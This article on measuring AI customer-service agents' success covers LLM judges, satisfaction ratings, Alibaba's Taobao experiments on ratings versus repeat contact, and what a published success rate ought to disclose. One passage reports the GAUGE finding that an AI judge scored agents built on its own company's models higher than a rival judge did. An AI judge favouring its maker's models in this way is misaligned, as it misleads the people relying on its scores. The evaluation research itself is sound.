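LLM judges are cheap enough to run on every conversation, but they need enough evidence to tell whether the task succeeded. In one of the web tasks, the agents had to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the confirmation page listed a Dell XPS 13. The judge treated one agent's purchase as a mistake until the researchers gave it the product page, which showed that both names referred to the same computer.

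High agreement with people can also make a judge look better than it is. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge that was given the correct answers agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 results. But the annotators had marked 43 as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 43. The judge accepted six of the seven answers the annotators accepted, which is encouraging, but seven answers are too few to establish its error rate.

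AI judges may also favour agents built on models from their own company. In the GAUGE study, Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge from Anthropic with one from OpenAI. After adjusting for how strict each judge was in general, they found that the Anthropic judge scored agents built on Anthropic's models 0.75 points (out of 7) higher than the OpenAI judge did. This didn't change the overall ranking, but it could push an agent over a fixed pass mark, so they advise setting such marks with a judge from another company.

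In close comparisons, the average of four judges picked the worse agent 31% of the time, as often as the best single judge did. Leaving pairs unranked when chance could explain the difference in their scores cut the error rate on the remaining pairs to 15%. A company with two similar agents should therefore pay for more outcome checks instead of more judges.

Machine-scored satisfaction solves the nonresponse problem, because software can score every conversation, but it doesn't solve the others. Bodhwani and colleagues asked two models to rate satisfaction. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human panel's (0.85 and 0.83), but the panel's ratings had no useful relationship with success. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its score matches human ratings even if the score couldn't be used to tell whether customers got their refunds.

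The easiest check is whether the conversation ended normally. It would have caught the broken agent that stopped mid-task and still got good ratings. But in the study's main comparison, only 3.5% of 1,485 failures were conversations that had been cut short. In the rest, the agent finished normally and got something wrong. So the check can detect one kind of fault, but the share of conversations that end normally is useless as a success rate.

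Bodhwani and colleagues suggest running lightweight checks on every change to an agent and repeating the more demanding audit when something important changes, such as the judge or the set of agents under comparison. For a deployed agent, a change in the survey's wording or timing is another good reason to repeat the audit.

### Ratings and repeat contact at Alibaba

Most companies can already check ratings against repeat contact, so it would be convenient if the two were correlated. Alibaba recorded both in two randomised experiments on its shopping site, Taobao.

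*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study, in which an AI assistant drafted diagnoses and solutions that human staff could send, edit or ignore. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 new staff had access to it. Customers rated about 15% of the 2.56 million chats, and 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days.

The second study, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI agent that handled standard requests itself while a worker supervised and could take over. It analysed 680,676 chats from August 2024, involving 647 workers. Customers rated 17% of the chats, and 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

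| Comparison with chats handled without the AI | Rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant available, all staff | +0.04 | No change |
| Assistant available, top-rated fifth of staff | −0.28 | +0.9 points |
| AI agent, all standard requests | −0.41 | +2.3 points, not significant |
| AI agent finished alone | −0.86 | −0.6 points, not significant |
| Staff took over after a technical problem | −0.01, not significant | +0.4 points, not significant |
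| Staff took over after software detected frustration | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Staff stepped in on their own judgement | −0.52 | −3.2 points, weak evidence |

Overall, the assistant raised ratings slightly without reducing repeat contact. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant made staff quicker and more proactive, but Alibaba's rules still limited what staff could offer. Customers may have had a better conversation but received the same refund.

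The AI agent lowered ratings substantially, but its effect on repeat contact was uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about −0.6 to +5.2 points, so the agent may well have left more problems unsolved. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the increase in repeat contact was statistically significant.

Chats that the AI agent finished alone had much lower ratings than similar chats with staff, yet customers contacted support again about as often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated rather than its ability to solve problems. That is plausible, but some customers may have given up, which the rate of repeat contact wouldn't show.

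Ratings fell and repeat contact rose when staff took over from the AI after software detected frustration, and when the top-rated staff had the assistant. When staff stepped in on their own judgement, ratings fell but repeat contact seems to have fallen too, which is an improvement.

These smaller comparisons are less reliable than the overall results. The last four rows compare chats with similar ones handled by other workers, and the researchers grouped the chats by what happened during them. A group selected for frustrated customers tends to look bad whatever the staff do. The result for top-rated staff may be partly regression to the mean, since people with unusually high ratings in one month tend to score closer to average in the next.

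A company relying on ratings would have concluded that the assistant helped solve more problems and that the AI agent solved far fewer. Repeat-contact rates don't support the first conclusion and don't settle the second. Alibaba would have to check a sample of orders to find out how many problems each system solved.

### What a published rate should disclose

Readers can judge a success rate based on user reports only if the company publishes enough to show how it got the number:

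- The denominator, including what happened to conversations that staff took over, topics the agent never received, and chats the customer abandoned.
- How many users received the survey and how many answered, separately for each agent if the company is comparing several.
- The share of counted successes that comes from silence, and how long the company waits before it counts silence as a yes.
- When users answered, and whether they could see the result by then.
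- How many tasks someone checked, how they chose them, who did the checking and what they checked against. The company should publish the audited success rate with its margin of error, and the shares of successes and failures that users reported as successes.
- Whether anyone trained the agent on the score, used it to choose the version on sale, or gets paid according to it.

If the vendor trains the agent on the survey, the company should check a new sample for each version.

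A shop might report that its agent handled 10,000 tasks in November, not counting 1,200 that went straight to staff. It surveyed every customer two weeks later, 4.8% answered, and 75% of them said the agent had done what they asked. An outside reviewer checked 200 random tasks against the order records and found that the agent had completed 120, or 60%, give or take 7 points. The shop didn't count unanswered surveys as successes, and nobody used the survey results to train the agent or set pay.
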